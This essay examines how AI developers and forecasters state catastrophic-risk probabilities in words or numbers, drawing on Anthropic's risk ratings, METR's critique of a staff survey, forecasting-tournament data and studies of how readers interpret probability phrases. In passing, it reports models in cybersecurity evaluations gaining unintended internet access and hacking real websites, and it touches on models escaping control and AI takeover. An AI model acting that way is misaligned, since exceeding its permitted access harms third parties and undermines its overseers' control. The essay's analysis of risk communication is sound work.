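Anthropic thought the risk had risen with Mythos Preview but still called it "very low". Readers know about the rise only because Anthropic added a clause about it, and the clause doesn't give its size. The same words would fit a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% or from 0.01% to 1%. Anthropic left the clause out of the executive summary of the Opus 5 card. It appears in the fuller rating that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5*, so someone who read only the summary would have missed the rise.

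Anthropic treats "low" and "very low" as different ratings, but it has not always kept them apart. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, where it had called alignment risk "low" but meant "very low". A month later, it relied on Fable 5's corrected rating when it rated Opus 5. In the February report, however, Anthropic rated two risks "very low but not negligible", one "very low", and one "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below these ratings, it called all four risks "low". "Low" therefore included "very low" in February, much as "likely" includes "very likely" on the climate panel's scale, but excluded it in the June correction.

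This makes some changes hard to interpret. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In the Opus 5 card, the company called catastrophic risk in this category "low but still not negligible". Without percentages, readers can't tell whether the company had become more worried or had used the broader sense of "low".

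### What would "very low" mean as a number?

Anthropic gave no percentages for the four ratings in the February report's summary, but it offered some guidance on its wording elsewhere. It would consider catastrophic sabotage "very unlikely" if AI models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if companies routinely let models do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These examples show what would make the company more worried, but not how worried it is.

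Anthropic put a figure on the size of the harm, saying it was most concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. But this is a proportional increase, so it could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5% or from 10% to 15%. The company also said it used "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and not according to the specific thresholds in some laws. Readers therefore have to estimate both the probability and which outcomes it covers.

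The missing figures matter because Anthropic relied on the "low" risk ratings when it concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Even an outsider who accepts every benefit the company lists can't check that conclusion, since the expected harm from a 1% risk of global catastrophe is a hundred times that from a 0.01% risk.

The August 2026 Risk Report shows how hard it is to calculate with words. Thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its argument claim by claim. Anthropic divided the main risk into several kinds of misalignment and treated the expected harm from each as a product of three factors:

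1. the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs
2. the harm to expect if it does
3. the fraction of that harm that the company's safeguards would fail to prevent

Anthropic filled in this formula with phrases instead of numbers. It considered undiscovered, severe misalignment that shows up across many situations "very unlikely", and considered itself "somewhat likely" to mitigate the resulting harm.

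The US intelligence scale, ICD 203, offers a rough way to put numbers on these phrases. On that scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. The scale doesn't include "somewhat likely", but "likely" means 55–80%, which would leave a 20–45% chance that the harm isn't prevented. Multiplying the two ranges gives a 1–9% chance of severe, unmitigated misalignment. Anthropic presumably meant something far smaller, since nobody would call 9% a very low risk. But then its "very unlikely" means a lower probability than the scale's, and readers can't tell how much lower.

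The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did a similar calculation with numbers. Hadshar, who wrote up a 2022 forecasting tournament with its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, lists his figures. By 2070, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people could feasibly build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position. If so, he gave an 80% chance of strong incentives to build and deploy them. He then put the chance at 40% that systems which avoid seeking power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than systems which don't but still look attractive to deploy. Finally, he gave a 65% chance that some deployed systems would seek power with a very large effect, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage. Together these come to

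0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135

or about 14%. All four numbers are judgments, and any of them could be badly wrong. But a critic who thinks the third should be 10% can put that in and get 3.4%. When thezvi disagreed with Anthropic's "somewhat likely", he could say that the company was too optimistic but not what difference this made to the result.

Risk estimates given in words can sometimes be checked against each other. Anthropic also considered misalignment that someone deliberately engineers, and called the risk from it "low". thezvi pointed out that the overall risk then can't be "very low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

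### More risk, or more uncertainty?

Anthropic's reason for dropping "very low" could also be read two ways. In its September card, Anthropic wrote that the new rating "reflects our increased uncertainty" after it learned of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. According to thezvi, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company did not notice until it reviewed its records, after similar trouble at OpenAI. He thinks Anthropic's argument in the August report led to "very low", and that the company chose "low" out of caution.

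Axios reported this a little differently in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), saying that the company had "raised its broad estimate" of the risk because of the incidents. Someone who read only that account would probably assume that the incidents had shown the models to be more dangerous, while someone who read only the card might assume that Anthropic's best guess was unchanged but that it trusted the guess less.

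Both could be right, because doubt about a very low estimate usually raises the overall probability. As an invented example, suppose a company's argument implies a risk of 0.1%, but after the incidents it sees a one-in-ten chance that its monitoring misses too much and the risk is really 5%. Its overall probability should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, almost six times the original figure, even though it still thinks 0.1% is most likely. If Anthropic had published its own estimates, readers could have seen how much of the change came from new evidence of danger and how much from doubts about its methods.

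Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the risk should be rated "low". But he rejected the company's claim that its list of eight routes to catastrophe was sufficient, and doubted that it would reliably detect a model trying to escape its control. Neither gave a probability, so we can't tell from the word "low" whether they had similar numbers in mind or his was, say, ten times higher.

### A survey with 50% as its lowest cut-off

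In February, Anthropic gave a "very low" rating to the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, either in AI or in another dangerous field. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, examined this rating in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found that the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

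The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, which it considered closer to "very low", or letting people enter any percentage.

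METR is one of the few to attach a number to "very low risk", and its 1% is well below what many readers might infer from the phrase. In the studies described earlier, British and Dutch intelligence professionals typically took even "remote chance" to mean well over 10%. Those studies didn't include "very low risk", but there is no obvious reason to expect readers to take it to mean less than 1%.

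Five of the 16 staff initially chose an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been considering "an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Afterwards, fifteen people gave the lowest answer and one had never answered the question directly. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate because one person hadn't answered directly, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

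This is a real disagreement that a reader of the Risk Report could have missed, although Anthropic had mentioned the five initial answers in the Opus 4.6 system card. Hedged wording was only part of the reason. Some staff had apparently understood the question differently, and asking for exact percentages would not have fixed that. Anthropic's sentence also described the answers after the follow-up, so a number would not have made it less misleading.

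METR had other objections to the survey. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which might have encouraged them to lower their estimates. The questionnaire began by telling staff that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their work accurately, because its own trials had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Finally, it thought that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

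METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low", based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Both organisations therefore endorsed the same phrase, although METR thought Anthropic had not justified it.

If METR and Anthropic had both written "0.5%" instead of "very low", readers could not have told from the figure either that they disagreed about the evidence. The disagreement was largely about confidence rather than likelihood. Readers know about it because METR published a detailed review, which Anthropic had the right to veto but did not. Anyone who replaces "very low" with a percentage still has to explain how they arrived at that percentage.

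### The spread that percentages show

To learn how far apart people are, a researcher has to ask them all about the same event and the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters, whom the institute recruited for their accuracy on earlier questions, and experts in several fields. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for two kinds of AI catastrophe:

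| What AI would cause | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain (counted as extinction) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain (counted as extinction) | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

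Hadshar's text lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The 88 in her table suggests she accidentally swapped the two totals.

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters' estimate. Their estimate for extinction was about eight times as high by 2100 and 200 times as high by 2030. These gaps remained after months of organised argument between people answering identical questions. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the table is a poor guide to what either group thinks now.

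The definition of the outcome matters almost as much as the choice of group. The superforecasters put the risk of a tenth of humanity dying at 2.13%, close to the experts' 3% for near-total extinction. If both groups had announced "a 2 or 3% risk of AI catastrophe", they would have seemed to agree.

A median also hides differences within a group. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions it rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' forecasts. The five AI experts who ranked in the top fifth at this had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the median for all 30 experts. Their median for extinction was 0.24%, lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The expert estimate therefore depends heavily on which experts are asked, whether or not the top scorers are better at forecasting decades ahead.

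The estimates Hadshar collected from elsewhere are even further apart. Toby Ord, a philosopher, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%, while Fodor's estimate for the same date was 0.0005%. Part of this 20,000-fold difference could come from definitions, because Ord counted anything that destroyed humanity's long-term potential, not only extinction. Metaculus forecasters gave 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than a tenth by 2100, and 1.9% for extinction.

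### Where the two groups disagree

The participants' written arguments suggest why their numbers differed. Teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. The doubters pointed out that recent progress might depend on trends that would not last, and that forecasters had a poor record on advanced AI. They also thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since people would defend themselves and millions live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. The more worried participants noted that an AI might need to succeed only once, and listed biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods.

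The point about remote places is a much better argument against extinction than against the death of a tenth of humanity. That may help explain why each group's estimate for extinction was at most a quarter of its estimate for catastrophe. Someone who heard only that the doubters considered an AI catastrophe "unlikely" couldn't tell which of these outcomes their argument was about.

After the tournament, the institute asked some participants how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform society to a comparable degree. The answers suggest that the two groups disagreed partly about timing:

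| Chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

With the extra century, the experts' estimate hardly changed, but the superforecasters' tripled. The institute also asked how likely extinction by 2200 would be if AI transformed the economy by 2070, meaning that it raised world output to more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. The superforecasters said 3% and the experts 5%.

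These comparisons are rough, because only 21 to 23 experts answered and the later questions defined extinction less precisely than the tournament's did. Still, much of the gap between the two groups disappeared when they assumed the arrival of powerful AI and looked a century further ahead. Nobody could have discovered this if one group had called extinction "very unlikely" and the other "a serious risk".

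In a follow-up study that it called an adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that much of the disagreement about existential risk from AI came from fundamental differences in worldview. Numbers can help people find such disagreement, but they are unlikely to remove it.

### Which phrases could both groups sign?

The tournament medians make it possible to check whether an agreed scale would have kept the two groups apart. This table gives the narrowest phrase that fits each median for 2100:

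| Median | Kent's table | ICD 203 (US) | Probability Yardstick (UK) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters, 2.13% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
| Catastrophe, AI experts, 12% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| Extinction, superforecasters, 0.38% | Below the scale | Below the scale | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
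| Extinction, AI experts, 3% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Very unlikely |

Using Kent's table, both groups could have written that AI would "almost certainly not" kill a tenth of humanity, while the three modern scales would have put them one step apart. For extinction, the British scale gives both groups the same phrase, and in practice the American one probably would too. The IPCC's scale has separate phrases for the two groups' medians, but its ranges overlap, so both groups could truthfully use "very unlikely" for extinction and "unlikely" for catastrophe.

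Most statements about AI risk follow no agreed scale for probability words, which leaves their signatories much more room to disagree. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38% and an expert who puts it at 3% could probably both accept that extinction is "very unlikely but not negligible", or that nobody can rule it out. Anyone whose probability is above zero could accept the second statement, and perhaps so could someone who has never thought of a number.

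It is unclear whether people from the two groups would sign the same phrase and believe that they agreed. The tournament asked for percentages, and no study seems to have offered such phrases to both groups and then asked the signatories for their odds. Kent did this with his board, but there is no equally direct example for AI catastrophe. Anthropic kept the same phrase for a risk that it thought had grown, and its survey grouped together every answer below 50%. Both examples show that the wording could have hidden a disagreement, but not that it did.

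A simple survey could test whether hedged statements hide disagreement. Researchers could show people from both groups a dozen hedged sentences about AI catastrophe and ask which ones they would sign, what probabilities they would give, and what probabilities they think the other signatories would give. A developer could run a similar survey before publishing a risk rating such as "very low". If everyone who approved the rating privately wrote down a figure between 0.1% and 0.5%, the phrase would have hidden little disagreement. If the figures ranged from 0.01% to 10%, the company would want to know that before publishing.

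### When a vague sentence is useful

Some writers leave the probability out on purpose. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of academics. The statement contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

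One defence of such a statement is that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. The tournament supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants, before and after it, how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to reduce different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. A superforecaster who put the risk at 0.38% and an expert who put it at 3% could therefore both have signed the 2023 statement in good faith, because both thought AI deserved more attention. If the organisers had insisted on a common figure, they might have lost one of these signatories or settled on an average that neither believed.

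Agreement was weaker on the institute's third question, which asked participants to imagine that nobody was spending money on catastrophic risks and to divide $50 billion among those risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that participants may have thought AI was underfunded at the time and should get the next dollar, even if nuclear risk deserved more money in total. A statement that calls AI "a global priority" is compatible with a budget that puts AI first or one that puts nuclear weapons first. It can help get AI onto a government's agenda, but it offers little help in deciding how much to spend.

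Even the comparison with nuclear war leaves room for different views. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. For extinction, they put AI at 0.38% and nuclear weapons at 0.074%. Someone who shared these estimates could call nuclear weapons more or less dangerous than AI, depending on which outcome they meant.

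This defence of vagueness applies less well to a company's risk rating. The 2023 statement was meant to unite people behind a request, whereas Anthropic's ratings are meant to tell outsiders how large a risk is. The company has no coalition to preserve, apart from its own staff. It may reasonably fear that a single figure would look too precise, but it could publish a range and explain how the range was estimated.

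A joint statement can also show where its signatories differ. In the tournament, each team wrote a shared summary of the main arguments while its members kept their own forecasts. People who sign a sentence about extinction could add their own probabilities below it, each with a definition and a date. Some would refuse, especially company executives who expect their figure to end up in a headline. Others might have no figure to give, and they could say so.

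## Are numbers read as they are meant?

People who sign a joint statement and add their own percentages trust readers to take those figures as intended. The case for numbers assumes that people misread numbers less than phrases. The experiments on agreed scales could not test this properly, because no reader saw a range by itself.

### The same forecast in words, numbers and both

David Mandel and Daniel Irwin added the missing group in 2021. They recruited 1,236 adults in Canada and the United States and introduced them to NATO's agreed scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then had everyone read about an invented crisis that threatened 1,000 displaced civilians. In one version, an intelligence analyst judged it "likely" that half of them would survive. In another, the range 60–90% followed the word in brackets, and in a third the analyst gave only "a 60%–90%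 chance". Other versions used "unlikely" and 10–40%, or gave the chance that half would die. Readers gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the analyst had in mind.

| What readers saw | Best estimate inside NATO's range | Average share of the reader's own range inside NATO's | Best estimate of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 40% | 40% | 23% |
| Phrase and range | 69% | 72% | 5.5% |
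| Range only | 69% | 75% | 2.6% |

Readers interpreted numbers far more accurately than words, and adding the phrase to the range made no measurable improvement. Readers who saw only a phrase could hardly tell "likely" from "unlikely", since the median estimates for both were close to 50%.

That last result is much worse than in other studies, and the wording of the forecast may partly explain it. The forecast was about "half" of the civilians, which could have led readers who were given no percentage to answer 50%. Since 50% lies outside both NATO ranges, every such answer counted as a misreading. When Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered within a point of 50%, the medians for both phrases moved into the right ranges. Readers of phrases still agreed with the scale less than readers of numbers did, so the advantage of numbers is probably real but smaller than it appears in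 the table.

Readers did not always follow the numbers either. When shown "60%–90%" or "10%–40%", 31% gave a best estimate outside that range. Some of this looks like carelessness, because about 19% of all participants gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest values, whichever format they saw.

A probability word can also make readers misjudge the number beside it. In a 2016 study of information about a cancer treatment, Knapp and colleagues described a risk as "up to 1 in 10", either alone or with a word such as "common". People overestimated the risk in both cases, but by much more when they saw the word.

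### What people do with a forecast

An official has to act on a forecast as well as understand it. In 1988, Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten had people judge chances in words and in numbers, then bid for gambles described in each way. The numerical judgments were more reliable, but the two formats led to similar bids.

In one respect, people even decided more consistently with words. González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992), in *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*, asked six analysts to estimate the chances of specific events in both words and numbers. Sixty other people then used the estimates to choose between lotteries and to bid for them. People often contradict themselves in such tasks. For example, someone may choose an 80% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $80 but bid more for the second. Participants showed the usual contradictions when they had numbers and significantly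 fewer when they had words. This result counts against the idea that numbers improve every decision, though consistent decisions can still be bad.

Whether forecasts are given in words or numbers also affects how people combine them. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) describes one task in which two advisers both gave a stock a 60–69% chance of rising, and most people concluded that the chance was 60–69%. When both advisers instead called a rise "rather likely", many people moved up to "quite likely" or "very likely". Two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved people down towards "quite unlikely", but two forecasts of 30–39% did not move them down.

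The right way to combine two forecasts depends on where the advisers got their information, so people don't necessarily handle numbers correctly and words incorrectly. If both advisers read the same report, the second forecast adds nothing and 60% should stay at 60%. But suppose someone starts at 50% and hears from two advisers with entirely separate evidence, each of whom would justify 60%. Each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they raise even odds to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. People who average the two numbers would stay at 60%, which is too cautious.

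Strueder and Windschitl note that people often ignore whether advisers are independent, at least when the forecasts are numerical. Nobody has fully explained why verbal forecasts have a different effect. According to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any single one. They doubted that people saw more new information in a second verbal forecast than in a second numerical one.

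Forecasters of AI catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments, so their agreement should not add much evidence. If readers treat these forecasters like the stock advisers, two experts who each call extinction "unlikely" could leave the public thinking it less likely than either expert does, while two who each say 5% would probably leave the public at about 5%.

### How people misread a percentage

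A speaker who says 50% may mean that the odds are even or that they have no idea, and it is hard to tell which in accounts of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Before the raid, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts settled on 40%, according to KUER (2014), a public radio station. A week after the raid, President Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" and explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. In other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. A lack of definite proof is a reason for low confidence, but it doesn't make the odds even, because definite proof could also be lacking at 40% or 80%.

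Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 50% chance may likewise mean "I don't know". A reader who takes the figure literally will think that this person considers catastrophe and survival equally likely.

People may also take a precise figure as a sign of good evidence. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of what verbal and numerical forecasts convey, Teigen (2022) observes that listeners tend to associate numbers with expertise, and to do the same with precision if it seems plausible. Rounding works as a hedge, so "about 10%" sounds more tentative than "13.5%". Multiplying several guesses easily produces a figure like 13.5%, whose decimal place comes from the arithmetic and not the evidence.

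Very small probabilities cause another problem, because people can read them correctly and still give them too much weight. Woodford (2023) describes a common pattern in choices between gambles. People tend to avoid risk when there is a small chance of a large loss, which helps to explain why they buy insurance, but they tend to seek risk when there is a small chance of a large gain. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, explains this by supposing that people act on a distorted version of the probability. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed this formula for the distortion:

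w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision. They estimated γ at 0.69 for losses, which gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%. A 0.4% chance gets about 2.2%, and a 3% chance about 8.1%. The 3% risk is 7.5 times the 0.4% risk, but a person who weighted them this way would act as if it were less than four times as large. Even if both numbers were printed, that person's decision would reflect only part of the difference. The formula describes ordinary gambles for money, so it isn't a reliable guide to the exact weight people give to extinction.

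People can also neglect rare events. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam's 2009 paper, *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, covers both errors. Underweighting is common when people learn the odds from repeated experience, because they may seldom or never see the rare outcome. Everyone has so far seen years of AI without a catastrophe, so a printed 1% might seem large to one reader and negligible to another.

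### A test on national security officials

People have long feared that percentages look too rigorous, but researchers had hardly tested this when *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) turned the fear into specific predictions. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who read them should be more willing to approve a risky action, react more strongly to good and bad odds, or see less need to gather more information. The participants were 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers on advanced courses, and 3,017 people recruited online.

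One experiment used invented plans for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some participants saw the odds written as phrases and others saw them as percentages. All of them used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

None of the predictions held. Online participants who read numbers supported action 0.45 points less than those who read phrases. Among 208 officials who judged all three plans, the difference was 0.10 points and could easily have been chance. A second group of 199 officials judged only the hostage rescue, and their average support was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with phrases. Their support for waiting was almost a point higher with numbers.

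This is good evidence against a large illusion of rigour, but it is less decisive because everyone who read the hostage plan learned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. A percentage in a headline about AI usually comes without that warning.

The numbers may also have made the rescue look worse than the phrases did. Friedman and colleagues converted "likely" to 65% and "very likely" to 80%. In the version that all 199 officials in the second group read, the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and, if so, soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The chance of both was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. But Mosteller and Youtz's averages for these phrases are 69% and 85%, which give 59%. Harm to civilians was "unlikely", which the same conversion turns into about 35%, although people on average read the word as about 16%. People given numbers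 may have been more cautious simply because they saw worse odds. If so, this might even have masked a small illusion of rigour. Friedman and colleagues leave the reason for the extra caution to further research.

### When officials have to supply the number

The other experiment found a harmful effect. The 208 officials and 1,561 people online answered 35 questions, mostly about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Roughly half of each sample gave percentages, and the rest chose among seven phrases. This is close to the trial Mandel later proposed for intelligence analysts, except that only five of the questions were about the future.

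People who gave numbers were less accurate. The size of the gap depends on what number each phrase stands for, so Friedman and colleagues tried several conversions and applied each one to both formats:

| Number assigned to each phrase | How much worse officials scored with numbers | How much worse online participants scored with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the percentages in that phrase's step, for each question | 14% | 11% |
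| Midpoint of seven equal steps | 11% | 10% |
| ICD 203's ranges | 8% | 5% |
| Mosteller and Youtz's averages | 6% | 4% |

The gap came from overconfidence. Officials who used numbers gave answers that averaged 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. One plausible reason is that somebody who feels nearly sure starts at 100% and comes down only to 95% or 90%. Somebody choosing from a list of phrases may express the same doubt with "very likely", which can mean as low as 80%.

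Even the smallest of these losses is much larger than the 0.7% that Good Judgment Project forecasters lost, on average, when researchers rounded their numbers to ICD 203's phrases. Asking untrained people for a number may therefore lose more accuracy than having them use a well-designed set of phrases. But a reader who misunderstands the phrase can still lose far more.

The least accurate participants accounted for most of the gap. Without the bottom quarter of each sample, it fell from 14% to 5% for officials and from 11% to 3% online. Among people in the more accurate half, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Friedman and colleagues suspect that training would reduce the problem, since an hour of it had made forecasters in the Good Judgment Project less overconfident. They still lean towards using numbers, provided that supporters don't claim the precision has no drawbacks.

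The danger for AI estimates is greatest at the ends of the scale, which people in this experiment used more often when they gave numbers. If asked for a number, someone who would have called extinction "very unlikely" might write 0.1%, and someone who would have said "very likely" might write 99%. Either could do so without having learned anything to justify the extra certainty.

### What a phrase conveys besides probability

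Mandel and Irwin judged formats only by how well readers recovered the intended probability. Teigen argues that probability phrases also serve other purposes, which can make them more informative than numbers.

A phrase can be positive, like "there is a chance", or negative, like "it is doubtful", even if both describe the same 30%. The choice of noun can show how the speaker feels about the outcome, as in "a hope" of peace or "a risk" of war. A speaker may also choose a weak phrase out of tact, or to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong.

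Phrases can also indicate where the uncertainty comes from. "I am uncertain" is about the speaker's knowledge, while "it is uncertain" suggests that more than one outcome is possible in the world. Teigen cites a study of two volumes of the *New York Times* by Ülkümen and others, which found that writers used words such as "likely" and "chance" more often with numbers and external evidence, and "sure" and "confident" more often for their own judgments. People keep this distinction even when they give percentages. In work by Løhre and Teigen, the same person might say "I am 70% certain" that a candidate would win, but only "it is 60% certain."

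This matters for AI because "there is a 10% chance of extinction" sounds like a measured property of the world, while "I put the chance at 10%" makes clear that the number is a judgment.

Numbers also take on a direction from the words around them. Teigen points out that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd while "less than 200" suggests that few turned up, although 150 people would fit both. Likewise, if a campaigner and a company both believe a risk is 7%, the campaigner can write "at least a 5% risk" and the company "a risk below 10%". Teigen suggests that speakers who want to be balanced may need to give both sides, in this case a 7% chance of catastrophe and a 93% chance of avoiding it.

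### What does p(doom) refer to?

Many people who discuss AI risk ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI leading to catastrophe. They often don't specify what counts as doom or by what date. "Doom" can mean human extinction, a takeover in which AI systems end human control, or the loss of most of the value the future could have had, which people might survive. Some people mean within the next ten years, others this century or at any time in the future. Someone who thinks today's language models are a dead end but a more capable successor would be hard to control could give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

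Even one person's views can produce several answers. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance that companies will build superintelligence this century, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. She thinks there is an even chance that strong new safety measures will be in place when they do. She puts the risk of a takeover at 40% without the measures and 10% with them, and thinks half of all takeovers would kill everyone. Her p(doom) could then be any of these:

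- A takeover, if superintelligence arrives without new safety measures: 40%
- A takeover, if superintelligence arrives: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%
- A takeover this century: 0.6 × 25% = 15%
- Extinction through a takeover this century: 0.5 × 15% = 7.5%

She would seem far more worried to an interviewer who heard only "40%" than to one who heard only "7.5%". The 40% also depends on what people do about the danger, whereas a p(doom) given on its own can sound like a fact about nature that nobody can change.

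Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks extinction is very likely if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, dislikes the term. He thinks people would learn more about each other's views by asking what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. He also doubts that people should turn rough intuitions into probabilities at all. In 2008 he wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers" and advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities.

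His alternative question also has problems. It doesn't specify whose policy it means, and an answer might combine several measures that would each be too weak alone. The word "prevent" is ambiguous, because one person may accept a policy that leaves a 10% risk and another may want the risk below 1%. Asking about policy can still show how someone expects a catastrophe to happen, which a percentage cannot.

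One writer who shares much of Yudkowsky's dislike of p(doom) replies that a range is still better than a word. The writer thinks most people should give a range such as "between 5% and 20%", because they have no basis for a more exact figure and because readers disagree about what "probably not" and "very unlikely" mean. Mandel and Irwin's experiment supports this reply, since people understood a range alone much better than a phrase.

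Using a number doesn't remove the danger of false agreement. A critic of such figures imagines two people at a party who tell each other only the average of a set of numbers. Both say "seven" and assume they agree, although their sets may have nothing in common. Similarly, two people who both give a p(doom) of 10% could be worried about different things, one about extinction by 2100 and the other about a takeover by 2035. They could have misunderstood each other just as easily by saying "a serious risk", but giving the same number may make them less likely to check. Some critics add that a high or low p(doom) has become a sign of belonging to one camp, so listeners may mistake an estimate for a statement of allegiance.

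### A hedged sentence, rewritten

Most of these problems come from what people leave out around the number. Suppose a researcher has written: "There is a real possibility that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe." With invented figures, a fuller version might read:

*If developers keep building more capable AI and governments add no safety rules to those in force in October 2026, I put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before the end of 2100 at 2–10%, with 5% as my best estimate. My confidence is low. The estimate rests on arguments and not on past cases, informed people give figures from well under 1% to over 50%, and two more years of safety research could halve or double mine.*

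| Addition | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Event: AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Extinction counts if it happens that fast. A takeover with few deaths does not. |
| Date: before the end of 2100 | A reader cannot take the figure as a forecast for this decade or for all time. |
| Conditions: continued development and no new safety rules | The figure describes a future that governments could still change. |
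| Range and best estimate: 2–10%, with 5% most likely to be right | "A real possibility" can no longer mean 0.1% to one reader and 40% to another. |
| Confidence: low, with reasons | A reader cannot mistake the 5% for a measurement. |

The 5% applies only if the condition holds, so it is not the researcher's overall probability. If she expects governments to adopt strong new rules, her overall figure may be lower. She would have to state that figure separately, along with how likely she thinks the condition is.

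The range and the best estimate work better together than either does alone. Dhami lists three ways to write a probability in figures: a precise number such as 75%, a range such as 65–85%, or a number with a margin, such as 75% ± 10. Experiments by Nathan Dieckmann and others suggest that readers given only a range decide where the truth lies within it according to their existing views. From the same range, a sceptic might remember "2%" and a worried reader "10%". Dieckmann and colleagues found that readers differed less when they also had a best estimate.

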